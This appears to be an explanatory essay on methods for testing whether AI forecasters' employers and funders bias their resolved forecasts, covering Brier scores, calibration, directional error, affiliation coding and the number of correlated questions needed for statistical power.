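# Scoring resolved AI forecasts by the forecaster's employer and funder

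## How a resolved forecast is scored

Many people who publish forecasts about artificial intelligence also earn their living from it. Some work for AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Some work for research groups that depend on donors worried about AI, and others hold university posts. Scoring forecasts by employer and funder can show whether those ties are associated with errors. A researcher collects forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known, groups the forecasters by who pays them, and compares how far off each group was and in which direction.

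The method can't be used on the question people most want answered, because nobody knows the true level of AI risk. Suppose an engineer at a lab puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, and a researcher at a safety charity puts it at 30%. There is no outcome to check either number against, so anyone who calls the first complacent or the second alarmist, going by the number alone, is assuming they know the true risk. The method can be used on forecasts that anyone can check in a year or so, such as next year's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI systems), next year's count of AI incidents or whether a bill passes.

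Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance: the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and it's debatable how much the quick ones matter. Evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, supports this concern. The follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. On those questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Doing well on benchmark questions therefore doesn't show that a group's risk estimates are sound. Short-run questions can only show whether a group leans one way on things that have already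 happened.

### Writing and resolving a question

A question is resolved when someone settles its outcome under criteria fixed in advance, and writing those criteria is a large part of the work. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) print their criteria in full in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey by the same institute, and 339 experts had taken part by late 2025. One of its first questions asked for the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Forecasters saw the best score when the question was written, 19%. Under the criteria, Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, provides the answer, and a harder tier of problems that Epoch was then adding doesn't count.

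The institute also wrote down what it would do if this went wrong. If someone changes the problem set, it will commission a run on the original version. If nobody reports a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models already exceed 90% and people have lost interest, it will decide with the help of at least three outside experts. If a model turns out to have trained on the test problems, the institute may adjust the value or disqualify it.

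In its third survey, the institute asked how much of their classroom time American pupils would spend with AI teaching tools. Forecasters read the question in opposing ways, so Murphy and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. Policy questions seem especially prone to this problem. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing its 2026 prediction contest, quote one on whether the US will enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order" that year. Two people who expect Congress and the president to do exactly the same things could still give very different numbers if they disagree about what counts as AI safety. If lab staff tended to read such a question one way and academics the other, a gap between their scores would reflect how they read the question, not what they expected to happen.

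When a quantity has no good data source, LEAP asks its own panel, on the resolution date, for a best estimate of the true value. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it is a problem for comparing groups, because the forecasters being compared help set the answer they are scored against. Karger and colleagues propose a method even further removed from actual outcomes, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict another team's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even on questions about 2050. But a bias shared by both teams would not lower either team's score, so a test for bias needs outcomes from outside the panel.

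### The Brier score and why it is proper

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common rule for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

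Researchers also report this score on other scales. Some add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so Karger and colleagues put the score for pure chance at 0.5. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a "Brier Index", on which perfect foresight scores 100% and always forecasting 50% scores 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that this rescaling doesn't change any rankings.

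The gap is squared to make the rule proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) formally defines a rule as proper if, when an event has probability p, no other stated value has a lower expected score than p. The rule is strictly proper if every other value has a higher expected score.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.8 chance expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she states 0.8. If she exaggerates and states 1, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. If she hedges and states 0.6, she also expects 0.20. In general, someone who believes p and states x has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Her choice of x affects only the second term, which is zero only when x equals p.

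Scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, fails this test. Our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for her honest 0.8, but only 0.20 for claiming certainty. In a study that used this rule, exaggeration would look like skill. A rule that only checks whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper but much harsher at the extremes. It gives an infinite penalty when something happens that was forecast at zero probability.

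All this assumes that the forecaster cares about the score. Murphy and colleagues note that even a proper rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts when prizes aren't proportional to accuracy, since a large prize for the top few gives people a reason to state more extreme numbers than they believe. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus accuracy prizes. That is little compared with a salary at a leading lab, and a forecaster who signs a public prediction may have colleagues, investors or donors in mind. A proper rule removes the incentive to misstate a belief to get a better score, but it doesn't affect these other incentives.

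### Accuracy, calibration and directional error

A good Brier score shows that a group's probabilities were close to the outcomes, but not whether they were too high or too low. Suppose three groups answer the same four questions, and "yes" means faster AI progress on every one.

| | Outcome | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 | no (0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
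| Question 3 | yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question 4 | no (0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Directional error | | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

Groups A and B are equally accurate, but they erred in opposite directions. Squaring the gaps between forecasts and outcomes removes the direction, so directional error is measured separately, as the average of forecast minus outcome with the sign kept. Half the answers were "yes". Group A gave "yes" an average chance of 70%, so it expected too much progress, while Group B gave it 30% and expected too little.

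Calibration, a third property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Group C is perfectly calibrated, since it said 50% four times and half of the events happened. It's also the least accurate of the three, because its forecasts didn't indicate which half would happen. Groups A and B are badly calibrated, but both gave higher probabilities to the events that occurred.

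Statisticians make this precise by splitting the Brier score into parts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes one version of the split, in which the score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. Group A's score breaks down as 0.13 − 0.25 + 0.25, and group C's as 0 − 0 + 0.25. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to questions with more than two possible answers. Older papers call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.

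A forecaster can have a directional error of zero and still be poorly calibrated. If he gives a probability of 0.9 to ten events, of which six happen, and 0.1 to ten others, of which four happen, he is overconfident on both sets, but his errors of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel. A group that is calibrated on a set of questions does have a directional error of zero on that set, because its average forecast matches the share of events that happened.

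For quantities, the directional error is the forecast minus the resolved value. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives examples from a survey about benchmark scores. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, the forecast was too high, at 88% against a result of 80.9%. The FrontierMath forecast of 40% almost matched the result of 40.7%. Someone who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would have concluded that forecasters expect too much.

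Individuals can also be accurate overall and still miss in a particular direction. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the forecasting group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where he had expected faster progress than occurred. This is weak evidence of a lean toward overestimating progress, because it's one question per person and the same three did particularly well on Cybench, where most people had expected too little.

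### Forecasts given as quantiles

Benchmark scores and incident counts are quantities, so surveys often ask for quantiles instead of a single probability. A forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below her 25th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th (the median), and a 75% chance of falling below her 75th. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median answers for these three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. A forecaster who gave those numbers would be predicting a 50% chance that the true figure falls between 9% and 28%.

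LEAP scores such answers with a rule called pinball loss. The penalty for each quantile is its distance from the outcome, multiplied by a rate that depends on whether the quantile was too high or too low. For the 25th percentile, the rate is 0.75 if it was too high and 0.25 if it was too low. These rates are reversed for the 75th percentile, and the median's rate is 0.5 either way. If the 2030 figure is 20%, the penalties for the three numbers above are 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.25 × 8 = 2. The unequal rates make the rule proper. Raising the 25th percentile by a point reduces the penalty by 0.25 if the outcome lies above it and adds 0.75 if the outcome lies below it, and these effects balance only when the chance of the outcome lying below is one in four.

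Calibration for quantiles is usually called coverage, and it is measured by counting how many outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges. Over many questions, half of the outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, a quarter below and a quarter above. If only 30% fall inside, the ranges are too narrow. Coverage doesn't show whether the ranges are too high or too low. Suppose two groups each have 10 of 20 outcomes inside their ranges. The first group has five misses below and five above, and the second has all ten above. Their coverage is identical, but the second group set its ranges too low.

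An overall accuracy score may not reveal whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* tested several measures on simulated expert estimates with built-in biases. The continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists as strictly proper, failed to detect important biases. A comparison of groups should therefore report the direction of their errors separately.

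### Which answer means faster, and which means worse

The sign of an error depends on the question's wording. The forecasting platform Metaculus hosted *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and it resolved "no". A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.3 has an error of +0.3, in the direction of faster progress. If the question had been whether the best score would stay at or below 85%, the same belief would have led her to give 0.7, the answer would have been "yes", and her error would have been −0.3.

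Before scoring, the researcher labels each question's valence, which is the answer that would mean faster progress or more harm, and flips the signs where needed. The labelling is done first because someone who already knows the results can usually find labels that support a particular conclusion.

The FrontierMath question is easy to label, but incident questions need a little more care. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 LEAP asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least a stated number of people. "Yes" clearly means more harm, but the headline forecast runs to 2050. A question that resolves sooner could ask whether Our World in Data's yearly count of reported incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm will be higher next year than this year. Here too "yes" means more harm, but the count also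 rises when people report more.

Progress and harm need separate scales because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A forecaster who expects models to improve quickly and behave well might err by +0.2 on capability questions and −0.2 on incident questions, and the average across both would show no lean. Some questions belong on neither scale. For example, a new AI safety law could follow from an accident, public worry or ordinary party politics. If a question has no defensible label as progress or harm, it's better to score it for accuracy only and leave it out of the directional comparison.

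With the labels fixed, directional errors can help test two claims about AI forecasters. The first is that employment at an AI lab tilts forecasts, presumably towards fast progress and little harm. Murphy and colleagues describe lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, whereas their average expert gave a 23% chance that 2030 would look most like the panel's "rapid progress" scenario. These forecasts disagree, but we need outcomes to tell whether either group was wrong.

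The second claim is that money from safety-minded donors biases forecasts, presumably towards more harm. LEAP records whether its experts have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much AI safety work. Of the respondents to its first survey, 28% had such ties, compared with 14% of the people invited. The institute counts self-description and research topic as ties, as well as funding. LEAP has also had funding from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. If donors' money biases judgement, it could also bias the people who write and resolve the questions.

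## Which groups are compared and what bias each is expected to show

To test either claim, a researcher has to put each forecaster in a group, but many people who forecast AI don't fit clearly into one. Both claims are about money, so the researcher should record each forecaster's employer, source of salary, grants and any shares in a lab. The researcher should also record past employers, because people often keep shares and friendships when they change jobs.

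Each of these facts should be recorded with a date, because it can change. When Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, Fortune (2025) noted that he had co-founded Open Philanthropy and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is also married to Anthropic's president. A forecast he made in 2020 and one he made in 2026 would belong to different groups. The default should be the forecaster's affiliation on the day of the forecast, since money from that employer or funder could have influenced it. LEAP uses the main affiliation that panelists report when they enrol, which can go out of date in a panel that runs for years.

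The choice of date also changes the size of the groups. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns, had 13 signatories, of whom five still worked at a lab and eight had left. A researcher who coded only current employers would put five of them in the lab group, while counting any past lab job would bring in all 13.

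### Three hard cases

The table codes three invented forecasters. "Philanthropic" here means that the person's pay comes from donors worried about AI.

| | Professor with a lab grant | Think-tank researcher | Safety researcher with lab shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | University | Think tank | Safety charity |
| Source of salary | University | Open Philanthropy | Several donors |
| Research grants | AI lab | None | None |
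| Lab shares | No | No | Yes |
| Past employer | Another university | Government | AI lab |
| Single label | Academic | Philanthropic | Philanthropic |

Suppose an AI lab's grant supports a professor's doctoral students. Her university salary doesn't depend on her forecasts, but the lab decides whether to renew the grant. The label "academic" is fair if the grant is 5% of her research budget, but misleading if it's 80%. Whoever scores the forecasts should therefore record the grant's share of her budget and when it comes up for renewal.

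The think-tank researcher's funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so a dataset that runs from 2022 to 2026 can contain one funder under two names. Its sources of money are changing too. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation worked for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* mentions that Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so it was fairly easy to trace a salary back to one couple. Now other donors can join each of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the public lists include only those who agree to be named.

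Some of the new donors may be lab employees. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts the combined pledge at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation and an estimate of the founders' stakes. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. If some of it reaches the think tank, the researcher's salary will come directly from a safety funder and indirectly from a lab's shares. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large labs.

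The rule also needs a threshold. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up LEAP, and LEAP pays its experts. If any payment counted, every lab engineer who took LEAP's money would be in the philanthropic group. Requiring that the funder pay, say, at least half of a person's salary avoids this.

The third case, the safety researcher with lab shares, closely resembles that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory of the open letter. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the shares he had earned and risked losing at nearly $2 million. Someone in his position who joined a safety charity and kept the shares would depend on donors who worry about AI, yet would lose money if an AI accident cut the lab's value. Owning shares gives a person a reason to lean one way but doesn't show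 that he does, since Kokotajlo acted against his own financial interest.

Giving each forecaster a single label keeps the groups large. Five yes/no variables give 32 combinations, some of which would be empty in a panel of 300 people. But a single label can hide the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose ten safety researchers have an average error of +0.10 on incident questions. If three of them own lab shares and average −0.05, the other seven average about +0.16. A reasonable compromise is to record every variable but choose one for the main comparison, such as the largest source of salary on the day of the forecast. The researcher can then use the other variables to check whether reassigning or excluding borderline people changes the result.

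### The expected errors

The next table shows which way each group's incentives would push its forecasts. The directions are relative to the other groups, because a surprising year can make everyone's forecasts too low or too high.

| | Capability questions | Incident questions | Policy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Too much progress (+) | Too few incidents (−) | No prediction |
| Philanthropic | Too much progress (+) | Too many incidents (+) | No prediction |
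| Academic | Too little progress (−), weakly | No prediction, except too many (+) for those who study harms | No prediction |

Lab staff have reasons to overstate progress. Investors and customers want to hear that the next model will be much better, and employees' shares gain value if people believe it. Safety groups also benefit from forecasts of fast progress, because donors have more reason to give now if dangerous systems are three years away than if they are fifty years away.

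Forecasts on capability questions can't be used to distinguish the incentive to sell AI from the incentive to raise money against its dangers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, that he expected powerful AI systems soon, probably during the current US presidency. The director of a safety charity could have written the same thing. If progress turned out slower, both would have made the same error, and we couldn't tell from the error which incentive had contributed to it.

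Both plus signs can be disputed. A lab that fears regulation has a reason to call its next model a modest step. Safety researchers may keep quiet about why they expect fast progress, in case a developer uses their reasons to go faster. Clark worried about backing policies that make sense only if powerful AI comes soon, so at least one senior person at a lab saw a downside to predicting it too early. Still, the incentives to overstate progress seem stronger to me than those to understate it, at least in public forecasts.

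Academics have their own motives. A professor who has spent twenty years on a rival approach to AI has something to lose if large language models keep improving, and a well-known critic of AI hype gets invitations because of that criticism. Older researchers also remember the "AI winters", when funders cut budgets after the field failed to deliver on its promises, and they may play down progress to protect the field's reputation. But a professor who studies language models benefits from excitement about them, and universities sell expertise, which is in demand when a technology looks both promising and dangerous. The minus sign for academics is therefore a weak prediction, and recording each professor's field would allow a firmer one.

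### Why incident questions separate the groups better

On incident questions, lab staff have a motive to expect few incidents, because incidents give governments a reason to impose oversight. Hilton and colleagues write in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Staff at a safety charity have the opposite motive, because the charity can raise money more easily when incidents are common.

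We can illustrate how much this helps with invented numbers. Suppose a year brings both more progress and more incidents than anyone foresaw, so that every group's forecasts would be 0.10 too low without bias. Suppose also that incentives shift each group's forecasts by 0.05 in the direction given in the table.

| | Capability error | Incident error |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Philanthropic | −0.05 | −0.05 |
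| Gap between them | 0 | 0.10 |

Both groups are biased on both kinds of question, but comparing them reveals the bias only on incident questions. The gap between the groups on those questions is the sum of their two biases, while on capability questions it is the difference, which can easily be zero. The surprise shared by both groups cancels out in both columns.

A gap between two groups on incident questions doesn't show which group is biased. A gap of 0.10 could come from bias in lab staff alone, in a philanthropic group alone, or in both. Academics may not be a neutral reference point, because those who study the harms of AI get more attention when harms are frequent. An academic critic could have the opposite bias to a lab employee, expecting too little progress and too much harm.

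Some people think labs gain from talk of danger, which would reverse the minus sign. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025), meaning that it was bending regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. A large lab can afford to comply with expensive rules that would put a start-up out of business. Talk of danger can also work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful.

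Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company, and Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had made much of his money by investing in technology companies. People on both sides of this argument about incentives had financial interests, which doesn't make either side wrong.

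If Sacks's accusation is right, Anthropic's staff should forecast more incidents than staff at other labs do, so the researcher needs to record which lab each forecaster works for. It also helps to separate questions about the whole industry from questions about the forecaster's own employer, because a lab might win favourable rules by warning about AI in general but would struggle to profit from an accident with its own model. The minus sign is therefore safest for questions about the forecaster's own employer.

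The philanthropic group has a plus sign, but its bias could also run in the other direction. In a post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. A reviewer hoping for such donations has a reason to forecast few incidents at Anthropic. One forum commenter predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also has a stake in this because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

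### Why policy questions have no predicted direction

Labs don't all want the same laws. Transformer reports that Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, even though the open letter's argument suggests AI companies would resist oversight. Lab staff as a group therefore have no single preferred outcome on a typical bill.

Even when we know what an employer wants, we can't infer which way its staff's forecasts will lean. Campaigners for a bill may say it's likely to pass, because people like to join a winning side. They may also say it will fail without more donations. Its opponents can discourage supporters by saying it will fail, or raise money of their own by calling it a serious threat.

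To test for wishful thinking, a researcher can record each employer's public position on a bill before the vote, then check whether its staff give a higher probability than other forecasters to the result their employer wants. This measures supporters and opponents of regulation on the same scale, but it leaves out employers that have taken no position, which will often include universities.

### Writing down the prediction first

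With this many competing explanations of bias, an analyst can explain almost any result after the fact. The analyst could say that lab staff who forecast too few incidents wanted to avoid oversight, and that those who forecast too many wanted regulation that would hurt their rivals. The analyst could also say that safety researchers who forecast too few were protecting the value of their donors' shares.

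As with the valence labels, the researcher therefore has to write down the predicted direction, the coding rules and the list of questions in each column before the outcomes are known. Where the table has no prediction, a large error in either direction is only an idea to test on later questions. Counter-stories also need predictions made in advance. Anyone who believes Sacks, for example, should commit to the prediction that Anthropic's staff will forecast more incidents than staff at other labs. The outcomes of older tournaments are already public, so the best substitute is to have people who haven't seen how any group scored do the coding and choose the predicted directions.

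## How directional error is estimated and how many questions it takes

Once the groups, labels and predictions are on file, the researcher can turn each resolved forecast into a single number, the oriented error:

d = v(p − o)

Here p is the stated probability, o is the outcome (1 or 0), and v is the valence label, which is +1 if "yes" means faster progress or more harm and −1 if it means the opposite. Multiplying by v ensures that the same belief gets the same error however the question is worded, so the forecaster in the earlier FrontierMath example gets +0.3 on both versions.

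A group's directional error is the average of d over its answers, but that average mixes several causes, which a statistical model can separate. For forecaster i in group k, answering question j, the model is:

d(i, j) = m + g(k) + f(i) + q(j) + h(k, j) + e(i, j)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| m | The average lean of all forecasters over all questions |
| g(k) | How far group k's lean differs from that average, which is what the comparison is about |
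| f(i) | How far this person leans away from the rest of the group on every question |
| q(j) | How far everyone missed on this question, including the surprise in the outcome |
| h(k, j) | A view that group k holds on this question only, for example because lab staff know about an unreleased model |
| e(i, j) | Whatever is left, such as a careless answer |

Without f, the analysis would treat 50 answers from one optimist as if 50 people had given them. Leaving out q would probably cause larger errors. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) scored seven language models as forecasters and found that differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Groups of people may differ more than those models did, but a group that answered easier questions would still look better for that reason alone.

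### The outcome cancels from the gap between groups

Suppose groups A and B answer the same question, and their average forecasts are pA and pB. The difference between their oriented errors is:

v(pA − o) − v(pB − o) = v(pA − pB)

The outcome cancels when we subtract one group's directional error from the other's. Over any set of questions that both groups answered, the gap between their directional errors therefore equals the gap between their forecasts, with the signs set by valence. A researcher can calculate this gap on the day the survey closes, and nothing that happens later will change it. If lab staff erred 0.10 further towards fast progress than academics did, that shows only that lab staff forecast more progress. The same is true for forecasts of quantities, because the resolved value also cancels.

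Resolution adds knowledge of which group was nearer the truth. In the previous section's invented example, a year brought more incidents than anyone foresaw, and the errors were −0.15 for lab staff and −0.05 for the philanthropic group. If the year had instead been quieter than expected by the same amount, the same forecasts would have had errors of +0.05 and +0.15. The gap between the groups is 0.10 in both cases, but the philanthropic group is nearer the truth in the first and lab staff are nearer in the second.

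The gap is exact only for the questions the groups answered. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about AI questions in general has to treat these as a sample, and the term h then adds uncertainty that extra forecasters can't remove. Psychologists have the same problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, the chance of detecting a real effect in such experiments typically stays below 100% however many people take part. The paper cites as a warning the old literature on "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risk than individuals, which relied almost entirely on one unrepresentative set of stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* gives methods for calculating how many people and stimuli such a study needs.

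### Comparing accuracy with the Brier difference

To find out which group was more accurate, we subtract one Brier score from the other:

(pA − o)² − (pB − o)² = pA² − pB² − 2o(pA − pB) = (pA − pB)(pA + pB − 2o)

A negative result means that group A did better. The squared outcome cancels, as *The problem with the Brier score* also points out, but the outcome itself remains. Group A does better when the outcome is closer to its forecast than to the other group's. On a single yes/no question, the group with the higher forecast therefore does better whenever the answer is "yes".

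Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, showed that the difference between the two groups' Brier scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between their squared distances from the true probability. We can't observe the true probability of an event, so we can't measure how far one forecast was from it. But the part of the score that depends only on the true probability is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

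The researcher also has to decide whether to score each group's average forecast or to average its members' scores. The members' average Brier score always equals the Brier score of the average forecast plus the variance of forecasts within the group. If half of a group says 0.4 and half says 0.8, the average forecast is 0.6, and the members' average score is 0.04 worse than the score for 0.6. Averaging members' scores can therefore make one group score worse than another only because its members disagree more. Directional error is the same under both methods.

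### How many independent questions it takes

Suppose group A gives every question a probability of 0.6, group B gives every question 0.4, and "yes" happens 60% of the time. Group A is exactly right and group B is 20 percentage points too low, which is a large difference for forecasting research.

1. On each question the Brier difference is 0.2 × (1 − 2o). That is −0.2 when the answer is "yes" and +0.2 when it is "no".
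2. The average difference is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.04.
3. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, 0.04 − 0.0016 = 0.0384.
4. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The normal distribution gives 0.84 for the first requirement and 1.96 for the second.
5. The number of questions is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0384 / 0.04², which is about 190.

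The formula in the last step comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to comparing language models on benchmarks. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. Miller also recommends working with the difference on each question, as the steps above do, because both models tend to do badly on the same questions and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty.

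Small differences take many more questions to detect. If the groups forecast 0.55 and 0.45 and the true frequency is 0.55, the same steps give about 780 questions, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Rare events can require even more. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.01 with a true frequency of 0.02 require over 6,000 questions, and the normal approximation becomes unreliable. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) deals with this problem in seismology, where most forecasts are close to zero. Questions about AI accidents that kill many people have the same problem.

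Testing whether group B's directional error differs from zero takes about 47 questions, according to the formula, since the error is −0.2 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier comparison needs four times as many because it effectively tests whether "yes" happens more often than 0.5, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The true frequency of 0.6 is 0.1 from that midpoint but 0.2 from group B's forecast of 0.4, and halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed.

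Simulations also show that a few dozen questions aren't enough. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others whose forecasts had random noise added. With 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs, and one with half as much noise did so in about 24%.

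### When one cause drives many outcomes

All these numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent of each other, and the outcomes of AI questions tend not to be. If a new training method makes models much better, scores on mathematics, coding and computer use may all jump in the same year. Forecasters who expected slow progress will then be wrong on all three because of a single mistake.

If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average outcome over n questions is:

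σ²(1 − ρ)/n + σ²ρ

Here σ² is the variance of a single outcome, which is 0.25 when "yes" happens half the time. Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.00175 + 0.075 = 0.07675, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.28. About 3.3 independent questions would give the same standard error, since n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 100 / 30.7.

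| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number, 100 questions | Effective number, 1,000 questions | Standard error, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.28 |

A standard error of 0.28 makes the test for a lean almost useless. The 95% range around a true frequency of 0.5 runs from below 0 to above 1, so an unbiased group could easily have a directional error of −0.4 in a fast year. At the same correlation, the 38 resolved questions from the XPT would count as about three independent questions.

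The relevant correlation is between outcomes after the valence labels have put them on the same scale. Wording half of the questions so that "yes" means slower progress doesn't reduce this correlation, because the researcher uses the labels to reverse those outcomes before averaging them.

Nobody knows the true correlation for AI questions, and 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation surely varies between pairs of questions, since two coding benchmarks have more in common than a coding benchmark and a count of incidents. The table shows that even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in the data, removes more than four fifths of the information in 100 questions.

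In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) used this variance formula to explain why the 56 state and district contests in each presidential election add few effective observations, since polls tend to miss in the same direction in many of them. They calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin.

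Their formula also suggests that spreading questions over more years would help. Two hundred questions from one year, with a correlation of 0.3, count as 3.3 independent questions. Twenty questions a year for ten years, with the same correlation within each year, count as about 30 if the surprises in different years are independent. That assumption is optimistic for AI, because one long trend may surprise forecasters several years in a row.

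Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help show who was nearer the truth. A thousand lab employees would let us estimate the average lab forecast very precisely, but their forecasts would all be scored against the same outcomes. Economists had the same problem with surveys of professional forecasters, who tend to miss the same inflation shock together. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) used an estimator that allows for errors shared across forecasters. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs didn't reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational, though they also give other reasons for the difference, such as their use of individual forecasts instead of averages.

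One common way to adjust for related questions is to sort them into clusters and calculate the standard error from the clusters. When Miller did this for a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled. But this method needs many independent clusters. If one cause drives every question in a year's tournament, there is only one cluster, and the data can't show how much results vary from year to year. The formula gives a standard error of zero in that case, because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

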